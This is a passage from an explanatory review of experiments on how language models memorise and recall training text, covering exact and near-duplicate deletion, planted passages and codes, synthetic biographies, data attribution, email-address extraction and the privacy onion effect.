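Liu and colleagues print random samples of the survivors for each filter. In one sample of twenty survivors of exact deletion, sixteen are forms or notices that a website repeats with a different name or date filled in. They include a genealogy site's text about surnames, a study-guide site's suggested citations and a Library of Congress notice about publishers' descriptions. The other four are ordinary prose, such as stock definitions of dyslexia and the Internet of Things.

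The samples change as the filter gets stricter. After the 20-token filter, the sample is mostly boilerplate but still includes a passage from the US Constitution on the supremacy of federal law. After the 10-token filter, nine of the twenty passages come from pages that give the title of a slide presentation and then repeat it as the start of a transcript. The title is in the prompt, so the model only has to know the format and copy the title. After the 5-token filter, the sample is mostly alphabets, numbered lists, a times table and repeated phrases.

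To trace survivors to their sources, Liu and colleagues took two from each of the three weaker filters and searched the training data for text fewer than 20 edits away. All six had such neighbours. One survivor was from the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. The exact filter had missed versions with a lower-case "state" or with some words left out, so these were still in the filtered data. Another survivor was a table giving the area of Raymond, Mississippi, and its neighbours were tables in the same layout for other places.

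The search took too much compute to run on more than these six passages, a small sample given that the model could still recite tens of thousands after their exact copies were deleted. Twenty edits in fifty tokens is also a loose definition of a near-copy. Still, the neighbours printed in the paper make it easy to see how a model could have put together the missing passage.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the texts a model can still recite after stricter filtering are more predictable. They gave these texts to the original GPT-2 XL, which was trained on different data, and to a second model of their own, trained on a separate part of the same web collection. They also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each text was a simple pattern. All three measures of predictability rose as the filters got stricter. The result from their own second model is hard to interpret, because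 its training data could contain the same boilerplate. But the three measures are consistent with the samples, and the researchers found no surviving text that required more than piecing together neighbouring texts or continuing a recognisable pattern.

### Why did a replication find a higher share?

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a newer model. It completed 74.4% of the passages, a much higher figure than in the earlier experiment, although it had never seen any of them verbatim. The model, OLMo-2-1B-Exp, is a version of OLMo 2 with 1.5 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 210 billion tokens. For this experiment, they replaced 1.1 billion of the tokens with other text from the same source. It was one of ten experiments they ran in a single training run, mainly to find out whether researchers can save money that way.

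The difference between 40% and 74% may come largely from the choice of passages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model still completes 90% of deleted boilerplate, such as licences, cookie notices and page headers, and 10% of everything else. The same model would then complete 40% of a list that is 38% boilerplate and 74% of a list that is 80% boilerplate. Boilerplate exists in many slightly different versions, so a list full of it would produce a high share almost automatically. The 74.4% figure doesn't show how much of the list was boilerplate.

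In Liu and colleagues' results, the smallest model had the shortest list and the highest share of passages it could still recite after they were deleted, which is weak evidence that the list matters. A small model probably memorises only the easiest and most repeated passages, which are also the most likely to have near-copies elsewhere. This is a guess, since the models differed in size as well as in their lists.

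The amount of training also differed. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained their model on about six times as many tokens (about 140 per weight, compared with 21 for Liu and colleagues' model of similar size), so their data would have contained more versions of a passage that appears in many versions on the web. Their web pages also came from a different collection. The other nine experiments could also have interfered with the result. Bordt and Pawelczyk designed a test for such interference, but they say it doesn't suit this experiment. I expect the effect to be small, since all ten experiments together altered only 1.8% of the training data.

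Comparing passages with similar numbers of near-copies across the two lists would separate the effect of longer training from the effect of which passages were chosen. Without that comparison, the replication confirms that a newer model can recite passages that were not in its training data verbatim, but it doesn't show that longer training makes models less dependent on exact copies.

### How much is a near-copy worth?

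The deletion experiments don't measure how much each near-copy contributes, but researchers at Imperial College London did, by planting passages with known numbers of copies. In the first version of the work, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), they had Meta's Llama 2 write 200 passages of 100 tokens each. They planted 100 in out-of-copyright books, ten times each, and kept the other 100 out. Then they trained an existing model with 1.3 billion weights further on the books.

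In one setting, the ten copies of a passage were identical. In the others, one copy was exact and nine were fuzzy duplicates, each with a fixed number of tokens replaced at positions chosen randomly for that duplicate. The replacements came from another language model so that they would be plausible in context.

The researchers then ran a membership-inference attack, which uses a model's predictions to guess whether a text was in its training data. They divided the trained model's prediction error on each passage by Llama 2's. A low ratio suggests that the passage was in the training data, because the trained model predicts it better than expected for a text of that difficulty.

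The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well these scores separate planted passages from those the researchers kept out. It is the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen passage from the other group. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

Ten exact copies gave an AUC of 0.90, and a single exact copy gave 0.59. When nine of the ten copies were fuzzy duplicates with 4 tokens replaced in each, the AUC was 0.87, and with 32 replaced it was 0.68. Copies with 4 changes therefore did nearly as well as exact ones, and even copies with about a third of their tokens changed raised the AUC above that of a single exact copy.

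The value of a copy is hard to read directly from the AUC, because the AUC can't exceed 1 and extra copies raise it less as it gets close. The latest version of *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, therefore converts the AUC into an equivalent number of exact copies. Suppose, as an invented example, that one exact copy and nine fuzzy copies give the same AUC as 6.4 exact copies. The nine fuzzy copies then add as much as 5.4 exact ones, so each is worth 0.6 of an exact copy.

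On this scale, a fuzzy duplicate with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was worth between 0.60 and 0.65 of an exact copy in the models tested, which included Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-2. With half the tokens replaced, it was still worth 0.13 to 0.19. When the researchers cut a passage into 20-token pieces and put ten random tokens between them, a copy kept 0.70 of its value. The same pieces scattered separately through the data were worth 0.48, so the model had learned something about how they fit together. Changing the order of tokens lowered the value more than inserting random ones did, to 0.53 when about 10% of all token pairs swapped their relative order.

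Meaning mattered much less than wording. Replacing 10 tokens with plausible alternatives gave a value of 0.65, and replacing them with random tokens gave 0.54. When the researchers asked three chatbots to paraphrase the passages, the paraphrases had values between 0.13 and 0.34, with higher values for those that kept more of the original wording. A copy with 15 random tokens in it, which would read as partly nonsense, had a value of 0.43, higher than any of the paraphrases. The researchers caution that they used fairly small models and only continued their training, and that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

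A high AUC is weaker evidence than recitation, because it can come from a slight improvement in prediction, far too small for the model to recite 100 tokens in a row. But the researchers also tested approximate extraction, in which the output must be close to the original but not necessarily identical, and they report that fuzzy duplicates contributed in a similar way.

Every planted passage also had one exact copy in the training data, so these runs show what fuzzy duplicates add to an exact copy, rather than what they can do alone. This is close to what the middle form of the claim is about. But a fuzzy duplicate can make a passage easier to guess whether or not the exact copy is present, so the rise in AUC from 0.59 to 0.87 may reflect better guessing, with little effect on the model's memory of the exact copy.

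### Why exact deletion leaves so much behind

The 2026 version also helps explain Liu and colleagues' result, because it estimates how common fuzzy duplicates are in real data. The researchers took 100 passages, each with about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama, a public training collection of 627 billion tokens. Its creators had already removed near-identical documents, but a passage can still recur within documents that otherwise differ. The researchers searched 5% of the collection and estimated by extrapolation that each passage had about 4,000 further copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Wikipedia articles about French towns are one source of such copies, since they follow almost the same template.

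They then calculated how many fuzzy duplicates would remain after deleting everything that shares a run of 50 tokens with the passage. About 2,500 would remain within 20 edits. If each contributed even 0.3 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, together they would have the effect of about 750 exact copies. This is a rough guide, since the planted passages had ten copies each and each copy may well have less effect when there are thousands. But for text as common as this, deleting the exact copies may remove less than half of what the model can learn the wording from.

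The researchers deliberately chose heavily repeated passages and don't expect a random passage to have many fuzzy duplicates. Liu and colleagues' passages were also unusual, because their models could already complete them. Both choices favour texts with many relatives, so we can't infer from either result how often a model could recite an ordinary newspaper report from related wording after the report was deleted.

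### Memory or prediction?

A model that completes a deleted passage may be relying on a memory of similar text, or the passage may simply be easy to predict. Prashanth and colleagues divide completions into three kinds that help to separate these cases. In recitation, the model completes text that has many copies in the training data. In reconstruction, it completes text that follows a simple pattern, such as counting or repetition. Recollection covers the rest, where the model completes rare text with no obvious pattern.

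The alphabets and times tables that survived the 5-token filter are clear cases of reconstruction. A model can continue a glossary's index from "H" to "R" without having memorized that particular glossary, so the survival of these sequences is not evidence that memories depend on each other.

The Sixth Amendment is harder to classify. No exact copies of the passage remain after filtering, so it can't be recitation if only exact copies count. It has no simple pattern either. The remaining category is recollection, but that is for rare text and plainly doesn't fit one of the best-known sentences in American law. The model is more naturally described as reciting a sentence it has seen many times in slightly different forms. To cover such cases, the definition of recitation has to include fuzzy duplicates.

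Many of the templates involve both memory and prediction. For the slide presentations, the model has to remember that "Presentation transcript" follows the title, but it can copy the title from the prompt. Similarly, for the Raymond table, it has to remember the layout from other towns' tables, but it can get the land area by repeating the total area, which comes just before it. A completion test counts all of this as a single success. The model remembers the template but may have no information about Raymond.

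A model should not be able to recite a deleted text if no related text remains in its training data, because it would have no source for the wording. The samples contain no example of such recitation, which suggests that the filters worked.

### Related wording can be enough for recall

These experiments show that related wording can be enough for a model to recite a passage. Liu and colleagues also found that a model can learn to complete a text from altered copies without seeing the original. They conclude that removing a text from the training data doesn't reliably stop a model from producing it, even after retraining from scratch.

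Liu and colleagues' filters always removed the target text, so their results don't show that a model needs related wording when it has the text itself. If anything, they suggest the opposite. After exact deletion, the models no longer completed some passages because the remaining related text was not enough, and some of these passages must have depended on their own exact copies.

The strict filters also provide some evidence that texts sharing facts or a subject, but not wording, are not enough for verbatim recall. Liu and colleagues deleted text only where the wording overlapped, so most accounts of the same facts in other words would have stayed in the data. If such accounts were enough, the model should often have recited ordinary prose even after the 10-token filter, but the sample for that filter contains almost none. This fits the planted-passage experiments, where paraphrases added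 little to recall.

One text that the model could still complete after the 5-token filter, a numbered list of US presidents, may be an exception. Given the first entry and part of the second, the model continued with the correct names and dates. No text with the same run of five tokens was left for it to copy, so it may have assembled the list from facts it had learned in other formats. This is possible because the facts and the layout determine nearly every token of such a list. The ferry report could not be reconstructed this way, since knowing everything about the fire would not tell someone how the reporter phrased it.

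## Does recall fall when the text stays and related texts are removed?

Few researchers have removed related texts while keeping the target text in the training data. Most who did used short or invented records, such as email addresses, four-digit codes and made-up biographies. Recall of these records often falls sharply when similar records are missing. There is hardly any evidence on whether the same is true of ordinary prose.

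### Addresses that surface late

Borkar and colleagues came closest to running this test for shared wording. They continued training GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real email addresses, mostly from the published mailboxes of the energy company Enron. Each address appeared once. They saved a copy of the model after every tenth of the training and gave each copy 25,000 ten-token prompts from unrelated web pages. Each copy wrote 256 tokens after each prompt, and the researchers searched the output for addresses from the training data. The original model produced none of the addresses from the same prompts.

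This test measures extraction rather than completion. The prompts don't contain the words that came before an address in training, so an address counts only if the model happens to produce it while writing about something else. The test therefore misses addresses the model could have completed if given the right words.

The model produced some addresses in the first copy saved after it had trained on them (immediate memorisation), but later copies no longer produced some of these. It produced other addresses only in a later copy, after it had trained on different text. Borkar and colleagues call this assisted memorisation, and late in training it was about three times as common as immediate memorisation. It also occurred in Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2B, and was less prominent in the smaller versions of GPT-2.

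To find out what in the later text made the difference, they went back to the last saved copy of the model that had not produced the address and repeated the next stretch of training without the text that matched the names in the address. The address itself remained in the earlier data. In this test, only 10 of 177 addresses still came out.

In the smaller test with fresh text, addresses came out in 35.7% of trials. This shows that an address doesn't need one particular batch of text to bring it out, but that most batches don't work. The test is a poor baseline for the deletion test because it covered only four addresses, replaced text instead of removing it, and has a reported margin of about 16 points. Borkar and colleagues also didn't filter the fresh text, so some of the successes may have happened because it contained the right names.

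Deleting text at random from the original stretch would leave much of the text with matching names in place, unless the names are so common that the filter removed most of the stretch. More than a third of the addresses would then probably survive, and the effect of the names would look larger than the gap of about 30 points between the two tests. This is a guess, since Borkar and colleagues don't report that experiment.

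They have other evidence that overlap matters. They trained a simple statistical model to distinguish addresses that had shown assisted memorisation from addresses with the same first name that the language model never produced. The strongest predictor by far was the number of two-token sequences an address shared with the most recent stretch of training text. Overlap with earlier text slightly lowered the predicted chance of assisted memorisation. This is consistent with recent overlapping text temporarily making an address easier to extract, but the predictors are correlated, so their individual weights are not very reliable.

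The experiment doesn't show whether the later text strengthens a memory or makes the address easier to guess. Many work addresses consist of a first name, a last name and a company's domain. A model that has just been trained on several texts about people called McCarthy, and has seen hundreds of Enron addresses, might produce the right address even if it retained nothing from that address's single appearance. Training a model on the same later text but without the 177 addresses would show how many of them it can guess. This is the row of the two-by-two design with the target removed. Without it, the result supports the middle form of the claim only for addresses the model could not have guessed.

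### Adding addresses

Borkar and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, adding related records. They made ten training sets from the same Wikipedia text. The smallest contained a tenth of their pool of addresses, and each larger set added another tenth, up to the full pool. They trained a separate model on each set and sampled from it with the same prompts, drawing each token at random from the 40 most probable ones.

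The model trained on half the pool produced 57 addresses from its training data, and the model trained on the full pool produced 283. This comparison is a little misleading because the second model had twice as many addresses to produce. Doubling 57 to adjust for this gives 114, and the second model still produced about two and a half times that number.

A fairer comparison tests both models on the same addresses. For every pair of models, Borkar and colleagues counted how many of the addresses in the smaller training set each model produced. In 41 of the 45 pairs, the model trained on those addresses plus additional ones produced more of them. The model trained on the whole pool produced more than seven times as many addresses from the first tenth as the model trained on that tenth alone. Borkar and colleagues calculate that a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in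 a hundred million times. This overstates the certainty because the 45 pairs come from only ten models, but the direction of the effect is clear enough.

The explanation is less clear. A model that has trained on more addresses may write addresses more often, whatever the prompt. Over 25,000 prompts, this alone would lead it to produce more of the old ones, even if its memory of each had not changed. Prompting the model with the words that originally preceded each address would show whether its memory had improved or it was only writing addresses more often. Removing addresses does not simply reverse the effect. When Borkar and colleagues deleted the addresses that the model had produced and trained again, the model produced other addresses instead.

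### Records that share only a format

Most of the added addresses had little in common with the old ones except that they were email addresses. A recent experiment at OpenAI isolates this kind of relation better. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, to rewrite clumsy emails in formal English. In some training examples, the rewritten email ended with a secret four-digit code that wasn't in the draft, so the model could produce the code only by remembering it.

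Instead of waiting for the model to write the code, they had it score all 10,000 possible codes and looked up the rank r of the true one. They convert the rank into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂ 10,000 − log₂ r

Exposure is about 13.3 if the true code ranks first and 1 if it ranks 5,000th, in the middle of the list. This measure detects memories that are much too weak for extraction.

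In one set of runs, the planted records appeared 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 times each. Codes that appeared only twice had exposure well above the level for a model that had never seen them, and the model could write out many of those that appeared four times. In another set of runs, every planted record appeared twice, and the codes had no more exposure than if the model had never trained on them. Records that appeared twice were repeated equally often in both sets, but the second set lacked the heavy repetition of other people's codes.

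Schwarzschild and colleagues used ordinary emails to keep the total amount of training the same, so the drop in recall can't be due to less training. But the runs differed in how much planted material they contained. If the six repetition counts were equally common, a record in the mixed runs appeared 21 times on average, more than ten times as often as in the other runs. The codes were unrelated to each other, so the repeated records can't have helped the model guess another record's code. More likely, the model learned from them that an email of this kind ends with a code and that the code depends on the sender. It then had to learn only the digits from a record it saw twice. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

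They also found that a secret seen a few times near the end of training could have higher exposure than one seen many times earlier. Deleting related text can move the target closer to the end of training, so a change in recall might come from that move rather than from the loss of the related text.

An older experiment found that records sharing only a format had an even larger effect. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then on questions and answers about some of the people. They then tested the models on the same questions about the other people, who had appeared in training only in their biographies.

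With one biography per person, accuracy was 4.4%. Giving the most common answer to every question would score about 3%, so the models had learned almost nothing that they could use in an answer. Allen-Zhu and Li then added another 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities, each with five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. The biographies of the original people didn't change, but accuracy on questions about them rose to 86.8%. With more natural biographies, written by Meta's Llama, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

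If we treat this comparison as a removal, it is close to the test that the middle form of the claim requires. Removing the celebrities' biographies while keeping the target biographies lowers accuracy from 86.8% to 4.4%. Another result serves as a rough control. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrities' biographies with Wikipedia articles and books, the model's general English improved but it still had trouble answering the questions, so the amount of text was not what helped.

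The celebrities' biographies also contain no information about the original people. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of data because no fact in it follows from any other, which separates recall from reasoning. The one exception in Allen-Zhu and Li's version is that a person's place of work follows from their employer. For the other five facts, better guessing can't explain the improvement.

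Allen-Zhu and Li looked inside the models to find out what had changed. When each person has only one biography, the same words always come before a given fact, so a model can predict that someone works in Menlo Park from their birth date and university without linking the city to their name. That doesn't help it answer a question that contains only the name. The celebrities' biographies vary in order and wording, so only the name reliably predicts what follows. Models trained on them stored facts more directly with the name, even for people with a single biography.

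Varied biographies of the same person raise accuracy slightly more than varied biographies of other people. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), a companion paper on how models manipulate knowledge, reports accuracy of over 96.6% with five varied biographies per person and 9.7% with one. Other people's varied biographies therefore gave most of the benefit of having several biographies of the same person.

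But this result is about answering questions, and verbatim memorisation behaves differently. Allen-Zhu and Li stress that a model can memorise its training text without being able to answer questions about it, as their models did when each person had a single biography. Without the celebrities in its training data, the model could still recite the biographies but couldn't use them to answer questions. For word-for-word recall, this counts against the middle form of the claim, at least for related text that shares only a format.

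Schwarzschild and colleagues' result fits this division less well. They tested the codes in the same setting as in training and still detected no memory of them without the repeated records. One difference is the amount of repetition. Two appearances may be too few for a model to learn a record without related records, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models until the models had memorised the biographies. If that is the reason, related records would matter most for texts that appear only a few times in training.

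### Facts in real documents

Separating the target text from related texts is easy with invented records but much harder with real documents, as an early retraining experiment illustrates. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a model's ability to answer a trivia question depends on how many relevant documents it has trained on. A document counted as relevant if it mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. For a question about where Dante was born, the relevant documents are those that mention both Dante and Florence.

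Researchers first found a strong correlation between a model's accuracy on a question and the number of relevant documents in its training data. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The researchers then trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on a large collection of web pages, chose several hundred questions, deleted all the documents relevant to them, and trained again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but changed little on questions with few, which neither model could answer well.

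The deleted documents included the ones that stated the facts as well as related ones, so this experiment doesn't show that recall depends on related text. Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand 300 documents that had been counted as relevant. A third contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something useful but not enough, and the remaining 40% contained nothing relevant. The experiment confirms only that a model can't easily answer a question when the answer is missing from its training data.

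The experiment also lacks a control for lost data. The deletion removed about 30% of the collection, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it somewhat worse overall. To account for this, Kandpal and colleagues looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted. But a generally worse model will do worse on those questions too. Training a model with a random 30% of the collection deleted instead would have shown how much worse.

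One of their smaller findings is more relevant to the claim. They also counted all documents that mention the subject, such as Dante. For questions where subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, this count no longer correlated with accuracy. So when a fact appears only a few times in the training data, having many more documents about the same subject doesn't seem to help the model answer. This evidence is only correlational, and models answered so few of these questions correctly that a small benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

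In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues came closer to removing texts related to real facts while leaving most statements of the facts in place. They were testing methods for finding the training examples responsible for a model's answer. They further trained mT5-small, a Google model with 300 million weights, on about 1.6 million fill-in-the-blank examples made from Wikipedia sentences. Annotations mark which examples state which fact.

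The methods rank training examples by influence scores, which estimate the effect of an example without retraining. In its standard form the score of an example d for a question q is

score(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here ∇L(d) is the gradient for the example d, meaning how the model's error on d changes as each weight changes. ∇L(q) is the same for the question q. H⁻¹ corrects for how sharply the error curves in different directions. If we ignore this correction, the score is high when a weight change that improves the model's prediction of d also improves its answer to q.

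Yu and colleagues measured error with the negative log-odds instead of the usual measure, and this change turned out to matter. In the usual score, a token that the model predicts with probability p counts in proportion to 1 − p. At p = 0.99 it has only a hundredth of its full weight, so the tokens the model has learned best barely affect the score. Using the negative log-odds removes the 1 − p factor.

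The researchers chose 50 facts that the model got wrong before this training and got right afterwards. These facts were stated in 11,522 training examples. The researchers deleted either those examples or an equal number chosen in other ways, then retrained the model. They compared it with models retrained on all the data, which on average correctly answered 86% of the 50 questions about these facts.

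| The 11,522 examples deleted | Share of fact-stating examples among the deletions | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts | Fall on other facts of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples annotated as stating the facts | 100% | 9 points | 1.1 points |
| Closest matches in wording | 76% | 15 points | 2.4 points |
| Highest influence, TRAK method as published | 13% | 8 points | 4.2 points |
| Highest influence, TRAK with the new measure | 24% | 40 points | 11.7 points |
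| Highest influence, EK-FAC with the new measure, ten strongest tokens | 28% | 46 points | 13.9 points |

The second column gives the average share of each fact's own statements that were deleted. Deleting every annotated statement of the facts lowered recall by only 9 points, while deleting the examples that EK-FAC ranked highest lowered it by 46, although 72% of the statements remained. Losing 28% of the statements should lower recall by less than 9 points, so most of the 46-point drop must come from the other deleted examples. The number of deletions can't explain the difference, because it was the same in every row, less than 1% of the training data, and recall of other types of facts changed by at most 4 points.

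*TRAK* (2023), which introduced one of the methods, reported an earlier version of this result. Accuracy fell by 34% when examples with high influence were deleted, by 12% when examples stating the facts were deleted, and by 10% when examples with similar wording were deleted. Yu and colleagues point out that these falls were measured from the original model's accuracy of 100% on the chosen facts, but a model retrained on all the data gets some of them wrong by chance. In their own runs this shortfall was about 14 points, so the falls of 10% and 12% may have had little to do with the deletions.

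The model had already trained on a huge amount of web text before Yu and colleagues began, and many of the 50 facts were presumably in it. If so, the Wikipedia examples may have taught the model how to answer a type of question whose answer it had already learned. This would resemble Allen-Zhu and Li's result, where training on other people's biographies let the model use knowledge it already had. Yu and colleagues say that some of the highest-ranked examples teach the answer pattern for a type of fact. So the finding probably doesn't mean that the model's memory of a fact depends more on other text than on statements of the fact.

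The pattern explains only part of the fall in recall. In the EK-FAC experiment, recall of other facts of the same type fell by about 14 points, less than a third of the fall on the 50 targets. So the remaining deletions also had an effect specific to those targets. They may have removed other sentences with the same answer, or statements of the target facts that the annotators had missed. If many were missed statements, the experiment removed more statements of the target facts than the table suggests.

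The examples were also selected by influence scores, which pick out those most likely to matter for these 50 answers, whatever their subject. The result therefore shows that a small set of other examples can matter a great deal, but not that text on the same subject generally does. The outcome also depended heavily on the scoring method. Deleting the same number of examples chosen by the TRAK scores as published caused a drop of only 8 points. A researcher who deletes what looks like related text and sees no effect may have deleted the wrong text.

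### The missing experiment

An experiment would settle the question for ordinary prose if it kept a natural passage in the training data and deleted other texts on the same subject, with random deletion as the control. A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that does this. Experiments that leave a whole subject out of training and test related knowledge are a coarser version.

Existing models may be enough to answer part of this question. Meeus and colleagues trained 1,000 models, of which about 500 had any given target in their training data. About half of those 500 also had any given second record. Comparing the roughly 250 models trained on both with the roughly 250 trained on the target but not the second record would show how much the second record helps when the target is present. The published influence scores don't isolate this effect because they average over models with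 and without the target.

This would work only for one or two related records at a time. Of the 500 models that trained on a target, about 16 would by chance have trained without any of five chosen related records, and on average fewer than one would have trained without any of ten. A newspaper report may have hundreds of related records, each with a tiny effect, so someone would have to remove them deliberately.

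That person would also have to decide which documents to keep. For the ferry report, deleting every document that mentions both the ferry and the fire would repeat the problem in Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, because some of those documents quote or restate the report. A cleaner experiment would delete documents in stages, each with its own random control. The first stage would delete articles about the ferry company and other fires at sea, but keep all coverage of this fire. The next would delete rival accounts of the fire that are worded differently from the report, and the last would delete near-copies of the report. Each stage would need separate scores for completion tests and factual questions, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models could recite some biographies without being able to answer questions about them.

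## Can removing other content make a text easier to recall?

If memory of a text depends on related text, removing the related text should make the target harder to recall. But training texts may also compete, so removing some may make others easier to recall. A similar effect appeared even in the small chain of linked entities, where deleting the link C–D strengthened A–B. An early demonstration of competition in trained networks used pictures rather than text.

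### The privacy onion effect

In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) studied image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 labelled pictures, and ran a membership-inference attack on each picture, based on how confident models are about it when they have and haven't trained on it. To get reliable scores, they trained 200,000 small models. They then deleted the 5,000 pictures that the attack detected most easily, trained new models on the remaining 45,000, and ran the attack again.

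They set the attack so that it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 pictures that a model hadn't trained on. Before the deletion, it detected 1.5% of all the training pictures, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that would be kept. After the deletion and retraining, it detected 0.6% of those 45,000. Removing the most vulnerable pictures had exposed another layer of vulnerable ones, which is why this is called the privacy onion effect.

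Deleting 5,000 random pictures changed almost nothing, so the smaller training set was not the cause. Another possible cause was that the deleted pictures had been taking up limited space in the network. In that case, filling the space with other pictures that are hard to learn should have hidden the second layer again. But when Carlini and colleagues added 5,000 randomly labeled pictures from a different collection, the second layer stayed exposed.

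A small number of particular neighbours had protected each exposed picture from the attack. Removing all 5,000 pictures raised the attack's advantage over guessing from 0.42 to 0.80 for the ten pictures whose exposure rose the most (excluding those with duplicates). Deleting only the 25 most influential pictures for each of the ten produced 56% of that rise. The same treatment raised the advantage only from 0.34 to 0.42 for ten randomly chosen pictures.

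This is weaker evidence of competition for memory than it may seem, because the attack, like counterfactual memorisation, measures a difference between models that trained on an item and models that didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first group gives a picture's label a probability of 0.95 and the second group 0.80. If deleting similar pictures changes these to 0.94 and 0.60, the attack becomes easier because the second group has become worse at predicting the label, although the first group has not become better. A test on text can avoid this problem by measuring whether the model produces the text.

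### Deleting addresses in rounds

Borkar and colleagues tested this with GPT-2-XL and the email addresses in its training data. Using one fixed set of prompts and greedy decoding, they collected every training address the model produced. They deleted these addresses from the data and trained the original GPT-2-XL again on the rest. The new model produced addresses that the previous one had not, so they deleted those too and repeated the procedure. After the fourth round, no more addresses came out, although other prompts might have produced some.

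Training the same model twice can also change which addresses it produces, so the researchers trained five more models on the full data as controls and gave them the same prompts. The models trained after a deletion produced more unique addresses than any of the controls. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the controls can produce the old addresses again, while any training address produced after the deletion must be new. Still, the result makes random variation between runs an unlikely explanation.

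In another variant, they deleted a random 10% of all the addresses instead of the ones that had been extracted. New addresses were again extracted, and more of them than in the controls. Random deletion had almost no effect in the image experiment, but the two experiments measure different things. The image attack measures the exposure of the whole set, whereas new addresses can replace old ones on the list of extracted addresses without making it longer.

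The first model was already close to producing the newly exposed addresses. Borkar and colleagues measured the addresses' perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. In the first model, the addresses that first appeared in later rounds had perplexities about as low as those it produced immediately, and lower than those that no model ever produced.

This suggests that an address may appear after another is deleted even if the model remembers it no better than before. Under greedy decoding, the model doesn't output an address that comes a close second. If the model gives a probability of 0.30 to the start of one address and 0.25 to the start of another, deleting the first and retraining can make the second appear with its probability still at 0.25. Borkar and colleagues compared perplexities only in the first model. Measuring the same addresses again after the deletion would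 show whether the model remembered them better or they appeared only because a more probable address was gone.

Competition between outputs may also explain why these results seem to contradict another of their findings, that adding addresses made a model produce more of the old ones. They saw that effect most clearly when they sampled tokens at random. The model can then produce an output that isn't its most likely one, and how often it writes any address may matter more. This explanation is a guess that nobody has tested.

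### The same text in a smaller corpus

The addresses came from additional training on a small dataset, but in *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights from scratch on web text. They planted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions in the training data, and randomly chose how many copies of each text to plant, from 0 to 256. The same planted texts made up 0.08% of a version of the training data with 100 billion tokens and 0.016% of a version with 500 billion.

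With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-weight model recalled the planted texts less well on nearly all tasks after training on 500 billion tokens than after training on 100 billion. The larger corpus didn't produce a worse model, since versions trained without the planted texts scored 80% on a set of school science questions with the larger corpus and 74% with the smaller one.

A single copy was barely detectable in the 8-billion-weight model trained on the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues used the simplest membership-inference attack to distinguish biographies they had planted in the training data from ones they had left out. Its AUC was 0.54 for one copy, where 0.5 is chance, 0.65 for four copies, 0.90 for sixteen and 1.0 for 64. Passages from little-read books needed more repetition, with an AUC of 0.73 at sixteen copies.

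The smaller corpus is a random subset of the larger one, so using it is equivalent to deleting four-fifths of the other training text at random while keeping every copy of the targets. Recall improves after this deletion, and the deleted text need not be related to the target.

Six further models, each with 1 billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens, show that timing matters. When Wei and colleagues planted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, it remembered more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. A model can thus forget a text while it trains on other things. In the 500-billion-token corpus, the copies of a text were on average five times as far apart as in the 100-billion-token corpus, so the model had more time to forget it between copies.

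Removing a small amount of unrelated text did not make the remaining text easier to recall. Wei and colleagues trained three more models, each with only one group of planted texts: passages and paraphrases, personal information, or test questions. Each model recalled its own group about as well as the model trained on all three. All the planted texts together made up less than a thousandth of the corpus, even though some items appeared 256 times.

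Wei and colleagues also made a rough test of whether related text helps. They planted passages from books with more than 5,000 downloads on Project Gutenberg and from books with fewer than 100, expecting the models to memorise the popular books better because people discuss them more online. The smaller models showed no noticeable difference, and the larger ones memorised the popular books only slightly better. Downloads are an imperfect measure of how much related text a corpus contains, and the two groups of books may differ in style. But the passages were ordinary prose, for which evidence is scarcest, and a strong dependence on related text should have produced a bigger gap.

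### Facts written one after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) partly addressed which later texts cause fading like that in the Hubble models. They invented facts that mostly conflict with common knowledge, such as a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained Qwen3-4B on one fact, then on ten others in turn, and then asked it about the first. They did this for 24 different first facts, with three runs each.

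They trained the model on each fact in one of two ways. In the first, it saw the same statement over and over in two fixed formats. In the second, it saw 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. The share of correct answers about the first fact was:

| | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact as a repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
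| First fact as varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

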